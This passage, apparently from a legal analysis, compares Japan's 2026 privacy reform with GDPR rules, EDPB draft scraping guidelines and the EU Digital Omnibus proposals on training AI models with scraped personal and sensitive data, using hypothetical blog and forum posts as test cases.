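The new Article 30-2(1) is the important provision for a scraper. It lets a company collect sensitive information that is currently public, without consent, if the company will use all of it for statistics creation or pass it on for that purpose. The company must announce its name and plans beforehand, keep the announcement up for as long as it handles the data, and stay within what it announced. The friend's post about the illness would qualify, because the provision does not restrict who published the information. According to 渡邉, the test is whether the data is public when the company collects it. On that reading, even a patient list that a hacker has posted might qualify, unless the regulator's rules exclude it or a court treats copying it as a wrongful means of collection.

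The exception does not cover every use of personal data in AI. 渡邉 suggests that pre-training on general language patterns can qualify, but that a system for scoring individual job applicants normally cannot. Fine-tuning on a particular person's habits, or feeding personal records into a chatbot to get answers about individuals, may also not qualify. A language model that repeats somebody's medical history does not fit the government's case for the exception, which assumes that the output has no link to particular people.

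That assumption goes back at least to 個人情報保護委員会's *個人情報保護法の制度的課題に対する考え方について* (2025), in which the commission argued that general statistics carry little risk once nobody can connect them to an individual. Adnkronos' *Japan Eases Privacy Rules to Boost AI Development* (2026) reports that four opposition parties voted against the bill because they still feared it could disadvantage the public. The upper house rejected an amendment that would have removed sensitive information from the exception.

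A second part of the reform also covers data that is not public. It lets companies give each other personal data to create statistics, and the government accepted in parliament that this could include unpublished medical histories with names attached. A developer could therefore obtain data from a hospital that it could not collect by crawling the web. Both parties must announce the transfer and sign a written agreement, and the recipient cannot pass the data on again under the same exception.

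Public announcement largely replaces consent. *AI developers in Japan face web disclosures to train on data* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft that the regulator's secretariat presented on 1 October 2026. Each transfer would have its own web page, which would name both companies and be open to search engines. The draft also identifies web scraping as a way of collecting public sensitive information. The commission has yet to discuss these proposals, and the draft gives no starting date.

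The main reforms must take effect by mid-July 2028, on a date the Cabinet will set. Until then, the current list of publishers applies, and a developer that copies someone's post about a friend's illness without consent still risks breaking Article 20(2).

The reform also lets the regulator impose financial penalties for the first time. According to A&O Shearman, a penalty requires a specified violation, a lack of reasonable care, significant harm, more than 1,000 people affected, and money or other consideration received for the conduct. The penalty corresponds to what the company received, so it could be large for a company that sells scraped records but close to nothing for one that releases a model for free.

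It is uncertain whether the regulator will use its new powers. In an interview with BUSINESS LAWYERS, *宇賀克也教授に聞く令和8年個人情報保護法改正* (2026), the law professor Katsuya Uga says the regulator has hardly ever issued orders, and has issued only one emergency order in twenty years. He blames the strict conditions in the old law, which the reform relaxes.

Japan gives the woman only a limited right to refuse. Under Article 35, she can demand that a company stop using data it holds about her if the company broke certain rules, no longer needs the data, or is likely to harm her rights or legitimate interests. The right applies only to data the company has organised so that it can look people up, so it may not cover raw web text. The reform gives people under 16 a broader right to make companies stop using their data, but it gives no comparable right to adults who simply dislike AI training.

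### The five laws compared

| Country | Who may have published the data | Purpose limit | Can the person refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | The person, or anyone who disclosed it lawfully | A reasonable scope, with consent if the influence on her is major | Yes, by clearly refusing |
| Brazil | The person, for the waiver of consent; anyone, if the company has another legal basis | The company must consider the purpose, good faith and public interest behind publication | By statute, only if the company broke the law; Meta had to offer a general opt-out |
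| South Korea | The person, directly or through someone else, for implied consent; anyone, for legitimate interest | A use related to the original disclosure, or a company interest clearly superior to her rights | Yes, she can demand that processing stop, with exceptions |
| Singapore | Anyone | A purpose that a reasonable person would consider appropriate | No |
| Japan, ordinary data | Anyone | The purpose that the company has announced | Only in limited cases, such as likely harm to her rights |
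| Japan, sensitive data now | The person, public bodies, academic institutions, the press and certain others | The purpose that the company has announced | As for ordinary data |
| Japan, sensitive data under the 2026 exception | Anyone, if the data is public when the company collects it | Only the statistics creation that the company has announced, which can include AI development | As for ordinary data |

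## Legitimate interest in place of consent under the GDPR

The GDPR has no general exclusion or exemption for public data. A name on an open web page is still personal data, and a company that copies it has a controller's usual duties. If a dataset mixes personal data with recipes and weather tables, the regulation covers the personal data in it. A developer needs a legal basis under the GDPR to copy the woman's blog post about her new job, item (a), even though the post falls outside India's Act.

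Consent will rarely be the legal basis for training AI on scraped personal data, since a scraper cannot ask everyone in its dataset and the EDPB does not treat a public post as agreement to AI training. Private developers therefore tend to rely on legitimate interest, under Article 6(1)(f). A developer can use this basis only if it or a third party has a legitimate interest, the processing is necessary for that interest, and the data subject's interests or fundamental rights do not override it. Those interests and rights are more likely to prevail if the data subject is a child.

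The EDPB's draft guidelines on scraping, published in July 2026, apply these conditions to generative AI. They cover private companies that scrape other people's websites or train on datasets that others have scraped. They leave out platforms that train on their own users' posts, and data brokers that scrape for resale without training models. In comments filed in October, EPIC, an American privacy group, objected to leaving out brokers, because the advice on limiting collection would then not reach the companies that do much of the collecting. The consultation closed on 30 October and the EDPB does not appear to have published a final version, so details may still change. Even a final version would not bind the courts, though national authorities usually follow the board's guidelines.

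### A lawful and specific interest

The EDPB defines an interest as the broader benefit that a company or someone else gets from the processing. The interest must be lawful, precisely stated, and real rather than speculative. In its 2024 opinion on AI models, the EDPB gave three examples that could qualify: developing a chatbot to assist users, detecting fraud, and improving threat detection in a computer system.

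A commercial interest can also be legitimate if it is not contrary to law. The EU's Court of Justice accepted this in October 2024, in a case about a Dutch tennis association that had sold its members' data to sponsors.

Precision is harder for a general-purpose model, because its developer may not know what customers will do with it. The board recommends that the developer state its objective, including whether it is commercial, public or scientific, and whether the model is for use inside or outside the organisation. Under the 2024 opinion, the developer should also give somewhat more detail, such as the type of model, its expected functions and any known details of its deployment. "To train a multilingual text model and sell access to businesses" would probably be specific enough, but "to advance artificial intelligence" is too vague.

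Few developers will fail this condition.

### Necessity and data minimisation

The second condition requires the developer to show that the processing serves its purpose and that no equally effective method would intrude less on people. If a model trained without personal data would serve the purpose, using personal data is unnecessary. The EDPB says that narrowing the collection, instead of scraping a wide part of the internet, may be crucial. Other options include synthetic data, which software generates to imitate real data, and pseudonymised data, in which codes or placeholders replace names and other identifiers.

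Whether a developer must narrow its crawl depends largely on the words "equally effective". A developer can nearly always say that less data would make its model slightly worse, and on a strict reading no narrower crawl would then be equally effective. But a footnote in the EDPB's 2024 opinion quotes a test that is stricter for developers, from Advocate General Poiares Maduro's opinion in *Huber* (2008), a case about a central German register of foreign residents. He wrote that an alternative need not be the most effective, and that "it is enough for it to be able to perform adequately". Under that test, the developer would have to explain why a narrower crawl could not produce an adequate model. However, an Advocate General only advises the court, and the 2026 guidelines keep "equally effective".

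The duty of data minimisation applies whatever the legal basis. It forbids collecting personal data that the purpose does not require, though it allows training on enormous datasets. A developer that wants a model to learn conversational French could limit its crawl to French-language forums, leave out sites used mainly by minors, and exclude bank and location data where it can. It should also leave out sites whose operators clearly oppose scraping. During and after collection, it should filter out phone numbers and other data with a recognisable format, and replace or anonymise what it can.

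The accuracy principle also applies, so the board recommends scraping official and well-maintained sources and recording when each copy was made. This advice suits a company register much better than a forum, where nobody checks whether users' remarks about other people are true.

Privacy World's law-firm commentary *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) objects that these duties assume a developer knows what it is collecting, even though the board admits that this is impossible with an unlimited crawl. The contradiction is real, but a developer can avoid it by crawling less. Not knowing what an unlimited crawl will collect is a reason to limit it, and the board's precautions read most naturally as a demand to do so.

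### The balance, and what people expect

The third condition, which weighs the developer's interests against those of the people whose data is used, decides most cases. The developer can cite its own interest and any benefits to others, such as better access to information or education. These are weighed against people's interest in controlling what happens to their data. The EDPB also cites a "chilling effect", in which people may censor themselves if they feel that companies are watching everything they write. A model connected to a search tool might also help someone identify the author of an anonymous post, and a model trained on faces or voices can produce deepfakes.

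The more private the data, the more it weighs against the developer. Financial and location data weighs heavily even though the GDPR does not class it as special-category data, which has stricter rules. The board also counts the volume of data and the number of people affected against the developer, and asks how likely each harm is once safeguards are in place.

Much then depends on whether people could reasonably expect the processing. The board says people are generally more likely to expect others to use data they made visible to everyone themselves. They may know that companies reuse online posts, but that does not mean they expect every use by every company. A privacy policy that mentions training is also not enough to show that people could reasonably expect it. Authorities should also consider the kind of site, its access restrictions, and whether the person is a minor or a public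 figure.

Canada's privacy offices considered what someone who wrote on a forum in 2010 could have foreseen, whereas Recital 47 of the GDPR refers to what a person can reasonably expect "at the time and in the context of the collection". If a crawler copies the 2010 post in 2026, the developer can argue that the author's expectations in 2026 count, since she could have deleted the post once she learned about AI training. That argument is fair for a blog she still maintains, but poor for a forum she forgot years ago or one that does not let her delete anything.

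#### Robots.txt files

People are also less likely to expect a company to scrape their posts if they know that the site blocks crawlers with robots.txt or a CAPTCHA, a test that only humans are meant to pass.

Few people have opened a robots.txt file, so its effect on expectations must come mainly from what the site's operator tells users. Data minimisation is a stronger reason for respecting the file. In 2024 the EDPB listed respect for robots.txt among the extra safeguards that a developer might add. The 2026 guidelines list it among the steps that the developer "should" take before collecting any data. Extra safeguards can tip the balancing test in the developer's favour only if the GDPR does not already require them. On this reading, the GDPR already requires a developer to skip blocked sites, so the developer will need something more to win a close case.

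Zyte's *Why Europe's new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark* argues that turning a 30-year-old technical convention into a legal barrier will disenfranchise users and create accidental monopolies. Zyte has a stake in the outcome because it sells scraping services, but part of its argument is sound. Website operators block crawlers for their own reasons, often to sell the same data under licence, and some of their users may not mind being scraped. Still, the legal barrier protects users who do mind and have few other ways to keep crawlers out.

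#### Login walls

The EDPB suggests that developers exclude personal data behind a login from scraping. It treats this as a safeguard, not a ban, so in theory a developer could scrape such pages and compensate with other measures. In practice, the developer would have to explain why people who chose a restricted audience should have expected a crawler to log in and collect their data.

The same caution applies to some open pages. A social network may send a scraper more than an ordinary visitor sees, such as timestamps and access statistics, and users cannot be expected to know this. The board gives the same warning about directories where anyone can look up a person's address.

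### Measures that can tip the balance

If the balance goes against the developer, it may add safeguards and weigh the interests again. Besides limits on sources, the two EDPB documents suggest that a developer:

- keep an opt-out list, which people can join before it collects anything;
- wait for a time between collecting the data and training on it, so that people can use their rights;
- let people object, or have their data erased, without meeting the GDPR's conditions;
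- replace real names and email addresses with invented ones;
- remove duplicates and take other steps against memorisation;
- let people report a prompt that makes the model repeat their data.

The board does not make it easy to tell which of these count, because it lists pseudonymisation and the exclusion of certain kinds of data both as ordinary duties and as extra safeguards. A developer that only meets the ordinary duties may wrongly believe it has earned credit for extra safeguards.

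Privacy World's more basic complaint about filters on a model's output is that they only hide any personal data that remains in the model, so the authority ends up weighing the developer's effort instead of the effect on people. The complaint is right about a person's loss of control over her data, which a filter does nothing to fix. But many of the harms the board lists, such as damage to someone's reputation, happen only when somebody sees the data, and a filter that works reduces those harms. It should therefore count for something, though for less than keeping the data out of the training set.

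### A public notice in place of millions of letters

Article 14(5)(b) lets a developer publish a notice instead of telling each person individually if doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The developer has to compare that effort with the effect on people of not being told, taking into account how many people there are, how old the data is and what safeguards exist. It makes this comparison for the dataset as a whole, so it does not have to write to a blogger merely because her blog has a contact form.

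The EDPB warns companies not to rely on the exception routinely unless they work on archives, research or statistics. Privacy World takes this to mean that commercial developers essentially cannot use it. That reading seems too strict, because one of the EDPB's examples lets an AI developer use the exception and does not mention research.

The public notice must contain the same information as an individual notice, plus the characteristics of the developer's crawler. If the developer cannot list every source, it should list as many as it can, describe the types it has left out, and explain why. The board recommends a searchable list of web addresses with collection dates. The woman could look up her own blog in such a list, so it would be much more useful than a general statement about "publicly available data".

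A developer does not have to collect extra data just to work out who someone is. If it cannot identify a person in the dataset, her rights to access, correction and erasure do not apply unless she supplies information that identifies her. She might have to send the developer her old usernames to find out whether it holds her posts.

### Six examples and the facts that decide them

The guidelines contain seven examples. The first concerns joint responsibility, and the other six show how the facts change the outcome.

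| Example | Situation | The EDPB's answer | Deciding facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A developer collects forum and social media posts going back twenty years | A public notice is enough | No direct identifiers, old posts, perhaps millions of people |
| 3 | A developer collects a closed group's discussions from the last two years to fine-tune a model | It must inform each member | Full names and email addresses, recent posts, only 5,000 people |
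| 4 | Someone uploads data to an open platform that warns users about scraping | She can reasonably expect AI developers to scrape it | No ban on scraping, and the platform told her |
| 5 | Someone uploads data to a platform that uses robots.txt and CAPTCHA | She cannot reasonably expect it | The technical barriers, and the platform's statement that it does not allow AI training |
| 6 | A company collects public voice recordings for a voice generator | It cannot rely on legitimate interest | No extra measures to protect the data or prevent misuse |
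| 7 | An organisation builds a text generator from open sources | It generally passes the balancing test | People clearly made the content public themselves, and the organisation adds a range of safeguards |

An ordinary web crawl falls between Examples 2 and 3, since it covers millions of people, as in Example 2, but includes many of their names, as in Example 3. The exception probably still applies, because no developer can write to millions of strangers. But the developer in Example 2 also excluded pages on which people were directly identifiable, so a developer that keeps those pages has a weaker claim to the exception.

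Examples 4 and 5 establish only what people expect. A developer that scrapes the platform in Example 4 must still show that the processing is necessary and weigh the other interests. Most sites fall between the two examples because they neither block crawlers nor warn users.

The recordings in Example 6 are as public as the text in Example 7. The company fails because it takes no precautions with material that someone could use to clone a voice. It might pass if it limited who could use the generator and marked its output as artificial, though the board does not say so.

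The organisation in Example 7 does nearly everything right. It limits memorisation and harmful output, helps people use their rights, and names its sources. It also uses only works that are out of copyright or whose owners have not objected to text and data mining. Privacy World objects to this copyright element because data protection authorities cannot decide whether a scraper has infringed copyright, and because the AI Act makes the EU's AI Office responsible for supervising those opt-outs for general-purpose models. The objection matters if the parties disagree about a licence, but less so if a developer simply ignored a clear opt-out, which an authority can see for itself.

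A bigger problem with Example 7 is that the organisation "exclusively" uses pages whose contents people clearly made public themselves, so it has to know who published what. India's exclusion requires much the same sorting, which the Indian industry association IAMAI called unfeasible. Most developers will therefore have to argue for legitimate interest on facts less clearly favourable than those in Example 7.

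### Three posts put to the test

Suppose a startup in Lyon is training a general chatbot it plans to sell. It crawls open pages, skips sites that block crawlers, and deletes phone numbers and email addresses but not names. It publishes a searchable list of sources, runs an opt-out list for two months before training, and filters the chatbot's answers.

The startup's interest is the same for every page, and it meets the first condition. Building a chatbot to assist users is one of the board's examples of a legitimate interest, the startup has a product planned, and nothing suggests that the project is unlawful.

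The necessity test is harder for the startup to meet. The startup needs examples of how people write about their lives, and open blogs and social media supply them, but it does not need to know which woman got the job. The model would learn about as much from the post if an invented name replaced hers, and the EDPB calls this kind of substitution particularly appropriate for language models. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it masks private individuals' names before training, which suggests that masking is feasible on a large scale. The startup could reply that masking tools make mistakes and cost money, or that a chatbot must be trained on the names of public figures, but she is not a public figure. An authority could reasonably find that collecting the data was necessary but keeping her name was not.

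**Her blog post (item (a))** is open to everyone, she wrote it herself, and it concerns her job. She had a chance to block crawlers or take the post down. With the startup's safeguards, the balance probably favours the startup even if her name stays in, provided it can answer the point about necessity. The result could change if she were fifteen, or if she blogged under a pseudonym and the chatbot could help readers identify her.

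**Item (b), the friend's post.** The startup's interest is the same, but the woman did not publish the post herself. She may not know that it exists, so she could not have expected a crawler to copy it, and she is unlikely to search a list of sources for a page she has never heard of. The rule of thumb about self-published data therefore does not help the startup, and Example 7 no longer covers its case. The content still matters, because congratulations on a new job do her little harm but a story about her divorce could do a lot. If her name stays in, the startup's case is weak for gossip and doubtful even for the congratulations. If the startup replaces her name and any other details that point to her, the effect on her becomes small enough that its case should pass.

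**Item (d)** is her post behind a login, on a site she chose that shows posts only to members. The startup would need an account to copy the post, probably in breach of the site's terms, and the board recommends excluding such pages. Masking would reduce the harm but would not make her any more likely to expect the copying. The startup should leave the post out, because its case for including it would be poor. The site itself is in a different position because it can notify its members, which matters in the litigation over Meta's training.

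This result is hard to apply because a crawler can respect login walls fairly easily but cannot distinguish (a) from (b). A developer that cannot separate them has to treat both like the friend's post, and either mask private individuals' names throughout or accept that part of its dataset may have no legal basis.

### Can a company's profit outweigh mass collection?

EPIC urged the EDPB to state more firmly when web scraping cannot legally be used for AI training, which EPIC believes is "nearly always". On this view, a company's wish to improve its product does not justify copying the words of millions of people who never dealt with it. Case law gives the critics some support. In a 2023 judgment on Meta, which the EDPB cites, the Court of Justice doubted that "product improvement" could justify very extensive processing that users could not reasonably expect.

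The reply is that the court was considering detailed data about each user, whereas a language model's developer usually wants very little data from any one person and has no interest in her as an individual. The model's future users also have interests, and Article 6(1)(f) counts those of third parties. Still, the small effect on each person is multiplied across an enormous number of people, and a leak of their data would badly hurt some of them. The board treats scale as a reason for more caution.

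The objection succeeds against an unlimited crawl that leaves names in, which is how developers built many well-known datasets, but not against a limited crawl that respects barriers and masks private people. "Nearly always" is therefore a fair criticism of much past practice, but too strong as a statement of what the GDPR permits.

### Objecting to something one has never heard of

When a company relies on legitimate interest, Article 21 lets people object on grounds relating to their particular situation. The company must then stop processing their data unless it shows compelling reasons that override theirs. But people cannot object to scraping they do not know about. Privacy World says that, in practice, no one reads the public notice addressed to everyone. The EDPB acknowledges that people find it difficult to oppose scraping, and that even those who know about it can do little to keep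 their data from being scraped.

A defender of the system can answer that the legal basis does not depend on whether anyone objects. The developer must pass the balancing test even for people who stay silent, including those who will never hear of the training, and the right to object adds protection for someone with a special reason. The system therefore does differ from an opt-out scheme that treats silence as agreement.

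An authority should therefore give a developer little credit for an opt-out that hardly anyone can find. The board's other ideas, such as media campaigns and a delay before training, would make the opt-out more useful to the blogger but would do almost nothing for the woman in the friend's post. Only masking or excluding her data would help her. Legitimate interest can still be a legal basis despite this objection, but a developer cannot rely on notices and forms to justify it. There is a further problem of what people can do once a model has learned from their data.

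### One interest for every future use

A general-purpose model can write poems, screen job applicants or impersonate someone. Critics can fairly say that no single interest covers all these uses, and that a developer who names "a general language model" as its interest has avoided saying what it wants the data for. If the purpose is that broad, almost any data serves it, so the necessity test excludes very little. The EDPB similarly says that a precisely defined interest gives a clearer view of the benefits and risks.

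The usual reply is that training and later use are often separate processing operations. A company that uses the model to screen applicants must justify that use separately, regardless of what the developer wrote years earlier. Later uses also count in the initial balancing test, because the board expects authorities judging the training to ask whether the developer has taken steps against foreseeable misuse such as deepfakes and fraud.

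The reply addresses the concern about misuse better than the concern about vagueness. It ensures that somebody examines the applicant-screening tool, but it does not establish how much personal data a general model needs. The board advises developers to state whether the project is commercial and whether the model will leave the organisation, but this adds little because most large developers would give the same two answers. For general-purpose models, the first two conditions will probably exclude only careless developers, so most cases will depend on the third.

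### Article 88c and its return as Article 88bis

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a new Article 88c of the GDPR that would expressly recognise legitimate interest as a legal basis for AI. The article was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, explains that companies could rely on legitimate interest to train, test and validate AI systems and models. *The EU Digital Omnibuses, AI and the Amish*, by the law firm Linklaters, says this basis would be presumed to apply to developing and operating AI unless people's rights and freedoms overrode the company's interests. Companies would have to minimise personal data and give people enhanced rights to opt out.

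The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, responded on 10 February 2026 in the *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion on Digital Omnibus*. They considered the clause unnecessary because the 2024 opinion had already confirmed that AI developers can sometimes rely on legitimate interest. PPC Land's *Europe's privacy watchdogs reject Commission's plan to narrow GDPR protections* reports that, if lawmakers kept the clause, the two bodies wanted it to refer expressly to the three-step test. They also found it unclear how far the unconditional right to object mentioned in the proposal's recitals would apply. The privacy group noyb read the opinion in much the same way. Its *Digital Omnibus* noted that companies would still have to carry out the test and that the clause left many other questions about AI training open.

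The member states then dropped the clause. A draft of 15 April 2026 from the Council of the EU, where their governments negotiate, explicitly opposed it, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Contrary to the headline, the decision was not definitive and would not have ended the use of personal data by AI. Without Article 88c, Article 6(1)(f) would still have provided the legitimate-interest basis that the EDPB already accepts.

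By early October, Ireland, which was chairing the Council's negotiations, had revived the clause in a leaked paper, according to noyb's *KI* (2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced, and the clause was now numbered 88bis.

Sources disagree about the new article's effect. noyb's *AI: EU Member States approve “digital expropriation”* (2026) says that processing personal data "in the context of AI" would automatically be lawful and that companies' profits would typically prevail over people's privacy. Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) says that the balancing test stays because it is part of Article 6(1)(f), to which the new article refers. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) also reports that Article 6 would remain the legal basis, and that there would be a right to object.

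If the clause does refer to Article 6(1)(f), "automatically" is too strong, because a company cannot rely on that article when a person's rights override its interest. The startup in Lyon would still have to explain why it kept the name in the friend's post. The clause would confirm that developing or operating AI can be a legitimate interest, which is the first condition, but most developers already meet that condition.

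noyb's worry is not groundless, however. Courts tend to assume that lawmakers add a provision in order to change something. A developer could argue that the legislature has now put its weight behind AI, and that authorities should find against it only in unusual cases. An express reference to all three steps, as the two data protection bodies proposed, would make that argument much harder.

The right to object might change more than the legal basis. The general right currently covers processing based on legitimate interest or a public task. Cornelißen reports that the Council's version would apply it, along with safeguards, to AI processing on any legal basis, such as processing under a contract. noyb says the Council's references to Articles 21 and 24 only repeat existing duties. That is true of scraping, which nearly always rests on legitimate interest and so is already covered. People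 whose data is scraped may do worse under the Council's text than under the Commission's, because Article 21 requires them to give grounds relating to their own situation, while the Commission had proposed enhanced opt-out rights.

None of this is law yet. Rudl expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and Parliament, the Council and the Commission can negotiate a final text only after that. Until they agree on one, developers have to work with Article 6(1)(f) as it stands.

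## Health, politics and other sensitive data found in scraped text

Suppose the friend's post in item (b) reports that the woman has multiple sclerosis. In the EU, a developer then needs more than a legitimate interest to copy it, because Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the processing of special-category data. Besides data on health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religion and sexual orientation, the category includes data on philosophical beliefs, trade union membership and sex life, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone. A short argument leads from this prohibition to the conclusion that nobody may train on the open web:

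1. Article 9 prohibits the processing of special-category data unless a listed exception applies.
2. Web-scale text always contains some special-category data.
3. Legitimate interest, the legal basis developers use, is not on the list.
4. Web-scale training is therefore unlawful.

ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (2026), a privacy professional's commentary, accepts that a strict reading of Article 9 would make large-scale training permanently unlawful. The EDPB avoids that conclusion, but only by limiting how far premise 1 binds a developer.

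The argument also has a gap. Premise 3 rules out legitimate interest, but the conclusion follows only if none of the listed exceptions covers the data either.

### The exceptions on the list

One of the ten exceptions in Article 9(2) is explicit consent, which a scraper cannot get. Most of the others concern particular settings, such as employment law, medical care, public health, emergencies and legal claims. The research exception applies only where EU or national law provides for it, so a company cannot use it merely by describing its training as research. That leaves Article 9(2)(e), which covers data "manifestly made public by the data subject".

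The EDPB requires an exception under Article 9(2) in addition to the ordinary legal basis under Article 6. Korff (2024), in *The legal bases for processing of non-sensitive and sensitive data*, argues that legitimate interest can serve as that legal basis for only three of the ten exceptions: a nonprofit's dealings with its own members, legal claims, and data that people have manifestly made public (Article 9(2)(e)). The disagreement matters little to a commercial scraper, which has to rely on Article 9(2)(e) on either view.

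### What the woman has made public

The EU's Court of Justice interprets this exception strictly. *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) concerned Meta combining its users' data with records of their activity on other websites and apps. The court asked whether a person had intended, explicitly and by a clear affirmative action, to make the data accessible to the general public.

The woman's forum remark about her own illness, item (e), probably passes because she wrote it herself on a forum that anyone could read. The answer would change if only fellow patients could read the forum when she wrote and its owner later opened the archive to everyone. A crawler would copy the same page in either case, and the page might not show whether the forum had always been public.

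The exception does not require the data subject to have foreseen AI training. But it lifts only the prohibition in Article 9, so the developer must still pass the balancing test for legitimate interest, where using health data counts heavily against the developer.

The exception for data that a person has made public does not cover the friend's post about the woman's illness, because the friend is not the data subject. *Schrems v Meta* (2024) suggests that the same applies even if the woman had already disclosed the illness on the forum. Max Schrems, a privacy campaigner, had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. The Court of Justice held that this did not entitle Meta to process other data about his orientation for personalised advertising. The case concerned advertising rather than training, but the exception depends on whether the person made the data public, and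 the friend's post is different data from the woman's own disclosure.

Her "likes" are harder to classify. Suppose her profile shows that she has liked a political party and a multiple sclerosis support group. In the 2023 ruling, the court held that people who click such buttons make the resulting data manifestly public only if they chose beforehand, with full knowledge of the facts, to make it accessible to an unlimited number of people. A profile that is public by default would not meet that test. If she chose a public setting, she made the two likes public. It is less clear whether she also made public the conclusion that she is ill, since people join support groups for relatives too. On a strict reading she did not, because she never said she was ill.

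The exception therefore covers some of the sensitive data in a crawl but almost nothing that people write about each other, and a developer cannot easily tell which pages qualify.

### How much of the web is sensitive

The Court of Justice interprets sensitive data broadly under Article 9 of the GDPR. In a 2022 case about Lithuanian officials' declarations of interests, it held that publishing the name of someone's partner can reveal sexual orientation, so Article 9 applies. A 2023 ruling added that it does not matter whether the information revealed is correct or whether the company was trying to obtain it. Korff quotes the European Data Protection Board's test, which is whether it is "objectively possible to infer sensitive information from the data processed".

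Under that test, a wedding announcement or a report of who attended a mosque can be special-category data. A filter that searches for disease names would miss both, as well as a post saying that a woman now spends her Tuesdays at a neurology clinic.

The EDPB also reads the 2023 ruling to mean that if a company collects data in bulk and cannot separate the items at the time of collection, one sensitive item makes the whole set sensitive. A crawler fetches pages one at a time, so a developer that filters each page on arrival can argue that it separates the items at collection. This argument is much weaker for a developer that stores everything and plans to filter it later.

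### GC and Others

The conclusion would also seem to make search engines unlawful, because they copy and index the same pages. The Court of Justice addressed this problem in *GC and Others* (2019), in which four people had asked Google to remove links from the results for their names. One link led to an article describing a man as a spokesman for the Church of Scientology. Another led to reports of a man's conviction for sexual assaults on children, which is covered by a similar rule on criminal records in Article 10.

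The court refused to exempt search engines from these rules, but held that the prohibition applies to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". A search engine becomes responsible when it lists a page in the results for someone's name. It must check the page if that person asks, but does not have to examine every page before indexing it. If the page contains sensitive data that no exception covers, the search engine may keep the link only if the link is strictly necessary for other people's freedom of information.

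The EDPB's draft guidelines say that this reasoning can also be relevant to scraping for AI, though not as a general exemption. A developer must show that four conditions hold:

1. Its processing has relevant similarities to a search engine's.
2. It processes sensitive data only incidentally and residually, never on purpose.
3. It is difficult or impossible to assess whether the material contains sensitive data, and so to avoid collecting it.
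4. The developer takes measures, within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities, to prevent the spread of such data.

"Incidental and residual" means that the developer does not intend to process the data but that some gets through despite its precautions. Knowing that this will happen does not disqualify the developer. The guidelines set no maximum, and the amount that remains can be large. If one in a thousand of *CuraWeb*'s 39.1 billion documents contained sensitive data and a filter caught 99% of those, 391,000 documents with sensitive data would remain.

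The second condition excludes a developer that wants the sensitive data. A company that copies patient forums to teach a model how people describe their symptoms is collecting health data on purpose. It would need to anonymise the posts effectively, and would still need an exception to collect them.

The third condition will become harder to meet as classifiers improve. A language model can already flag a mention of illness on a page, although doing this for billions of pages costs money. The EDPB expects developers to keep up with the state of the art, so they may have to take steps for a new model that counted as impossible for an earlier one.

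### Four stages of measures

The fourth condition contains most of the work. The EDPB sets out minimum measures for four stages, which the friend's post can illustrate.

Before collection, the developer defines precise criteria and filters out special-category data. It also excludes sites that by their nature contain such data and those used mainly by minors. This would remove a patient forum, but not the friend's post if it appeared on a general blogging site.

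After collection, the developer deletes any sensitive data that got through, immediately or as soon as it identifies the data. If the woman asks for deletion, she only needs to give a plausible indication that the data falls under Article 9, without producing a medical certificate. However, she can only make the request if she knows that the post exists.

**During development**, the developer tests the model, makes it resistant to attacks that extract training data, and adds output filters. If the post is still in the training set, these measures should stop a stranger from learning her diagnosis by asking the chatbot about her.

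Once the model is in use, the company that runs it as part of an AI system constantly monitors its answers. If the model still reveals the diagnosis, the company must act at once, for example by strengthening the filter or blocking certain prompts. In the longer term, the EDPB wants companies to consider unlearning, a set of techniques for removing the influence of chosen data from a model.

The developer must be able to prove that its measures work and must check them regularly. In *GC and Others*, the court allowed search engines to wait for a request, whereas the EDPB wants a developer to act before anyone complains, so the judgment helps developers less than its wording about "capabilities" might suggest.

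### Is a developer like a search engine?

Critics can object that a developer chooses its data, while a search engine indexes what others publish. A search engine has to cover most of the web to be useful, but a developer can train a good model on a selection. A search engine also sends readers to pages that others control and can drop a link quickly, whereas a developer keeps its own copy of the data and builds a product from which it cannot easily remove anything. The court also gave weight to people's freedom to find information, which a link serves more directly than model parameters do.

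Search companies and AI developers differ less than this suggests. Search companies also decide what to crawl and how to rank it, and they can't read every page beforehand either. Search is more intrusive in one respect, because anyone who types the woman's name gets an organised list of pages about her, whereas a developer training a general model has no particular interest in her.

The EDPB's better answer is that a developer's freedom to choose its sources is one of its "powers". The developer must therefore choose them so as to avoid sensitive data, and only the sensitive data that remains after that effort is treated leniently. This meets the objection for a developer that has really selected its sources, but not for one that crawls without limits, because its decision not to select is the reason its dataset contains sensitive data.

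The analogy is still legally uncertain. The EDPB does not say which similarities to a search engine are "relevant", and the Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on AI training under Article 9. An appeal court in Cologne used similar reasoning in 2025 when it refused to stop Meta from training on public posts. But if the Court of Justice rejected the analogy, a developer that had followed all four stages would still lack an exception for the friend's post.

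### Article 9(2)(k)

The Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would remove that uncertainty by adding an exception, Article 9(2)(k), for the development and operation of AI. According to a presidency note from the Council of the EU, it would apply where a company does not aim to process special-category data but some remains in its material. The company would have to try to avoid collecting such data and remove any it found. If removal took disproportionate effort, it would have to protect the data instead.

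The member states kept the idea in the negotiating position they adopted in October 2026, although Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Cornelißen reports that this version allows sensitive data in training material only if it is there incidentally, and requires companies to delete any they find. If deletion is technically impossible, the company must keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

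A Council draft of 21 May 2026 shows that the member states had been tightening the text. It allowed a company to skip deletion only if it was impossible or took "manifestly" disproportionate effort. It also required regular checks and full documentation. The exception would not cover sensitive data that users type into a chatbot, or data the company needs for its purpose. A company building a diagnostic model from patients' posts would therefore still need one of the existing exceptions.

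That draft gave re-engineering a model as an example of disproportionate effort. This is a large concession, because a developer that finds the woman's diagnosis in a finished model could usually filter the model's answers instead of retraining it. The developer would still have to delete the post from the stored dataset, since that would be easy.

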